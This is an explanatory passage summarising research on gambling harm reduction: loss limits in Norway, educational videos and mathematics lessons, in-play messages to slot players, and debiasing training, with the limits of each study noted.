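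The size of a voluntary loss limit may still help predict a person's later gambling. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* compared the limits that gamblers set in 2021, in Norwegian kroner, with their gambling in 2023. People with higher limits tended to place more bets, lose more and face a greater risk of gambling problems. The higher limits may not have caused these outcomes, since people who expect to gamble heavily have reason to choose a high limit.

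Compulsory limits look more promising, though the evidence is thin. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes a review by Delfabbro and King, who thought Norway's experience suggested that compulsory limits may be the only effective kind. They also warned that the gamblers at highest risk might move to less regulated sites.

The same paper reports a survey of 2,352 online customers of Norsk Tipping, a Norwegian operator that had introduced a monthly loss limit covering all its games. Four-fifths approved of the limit, and very few said they gambled elsewhere after reaching it. But customers who had left for other sites may have been less likely to answer, and people don't always report their gambling accurately.

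### What teaching changes

Teaching people about their mistakes may not help much. Arkes and Blumer's economics students did hardly better than other students on the ski-trip question. More specific lessons can do better. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes Wohl and colleagues' test of an animated video about keeping to limits, which involved 242 people without gambling problems. Participants who saw the video reported fewer mistaken beliefs about gambling, and the improvement was still present 30 days later.

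Correcting people's beliefs about gambling does not necessarily make them gamble less. Robert Williams and Dennis Connolly taught university students the mathematics of gambling and reported the results in 2006. Six months after the lessons, the students were better at calculating odds and more resistant to gambling fallacies than students who had not been taught, but they gambled just as much. This is less surprising if they gambled for fun or to win back losses, since knowing the odds removes neither motive.

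A message during play reaches people while they are deciding. The same review of harm-reduction tools describes a study of about 70,000 online slot-machine players, some of whom saw a message comparing their gambling with other people's. This message made players more likely to end their session than a simpler one did, but it appeared only after 1,000 spins, and very few sessions lasted that long.

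There is some evidence that training can carry over to later decisions without a reminder. In a 2019 study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge, 290 graduate students received a single training session on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They had the session either before or after solving a business case that seemed unrelated to it. Those trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their initial hypothesis. Similar training might help a player who dismisses every loss as bad luck, but the study did not test gambling or decisions made after a loss.
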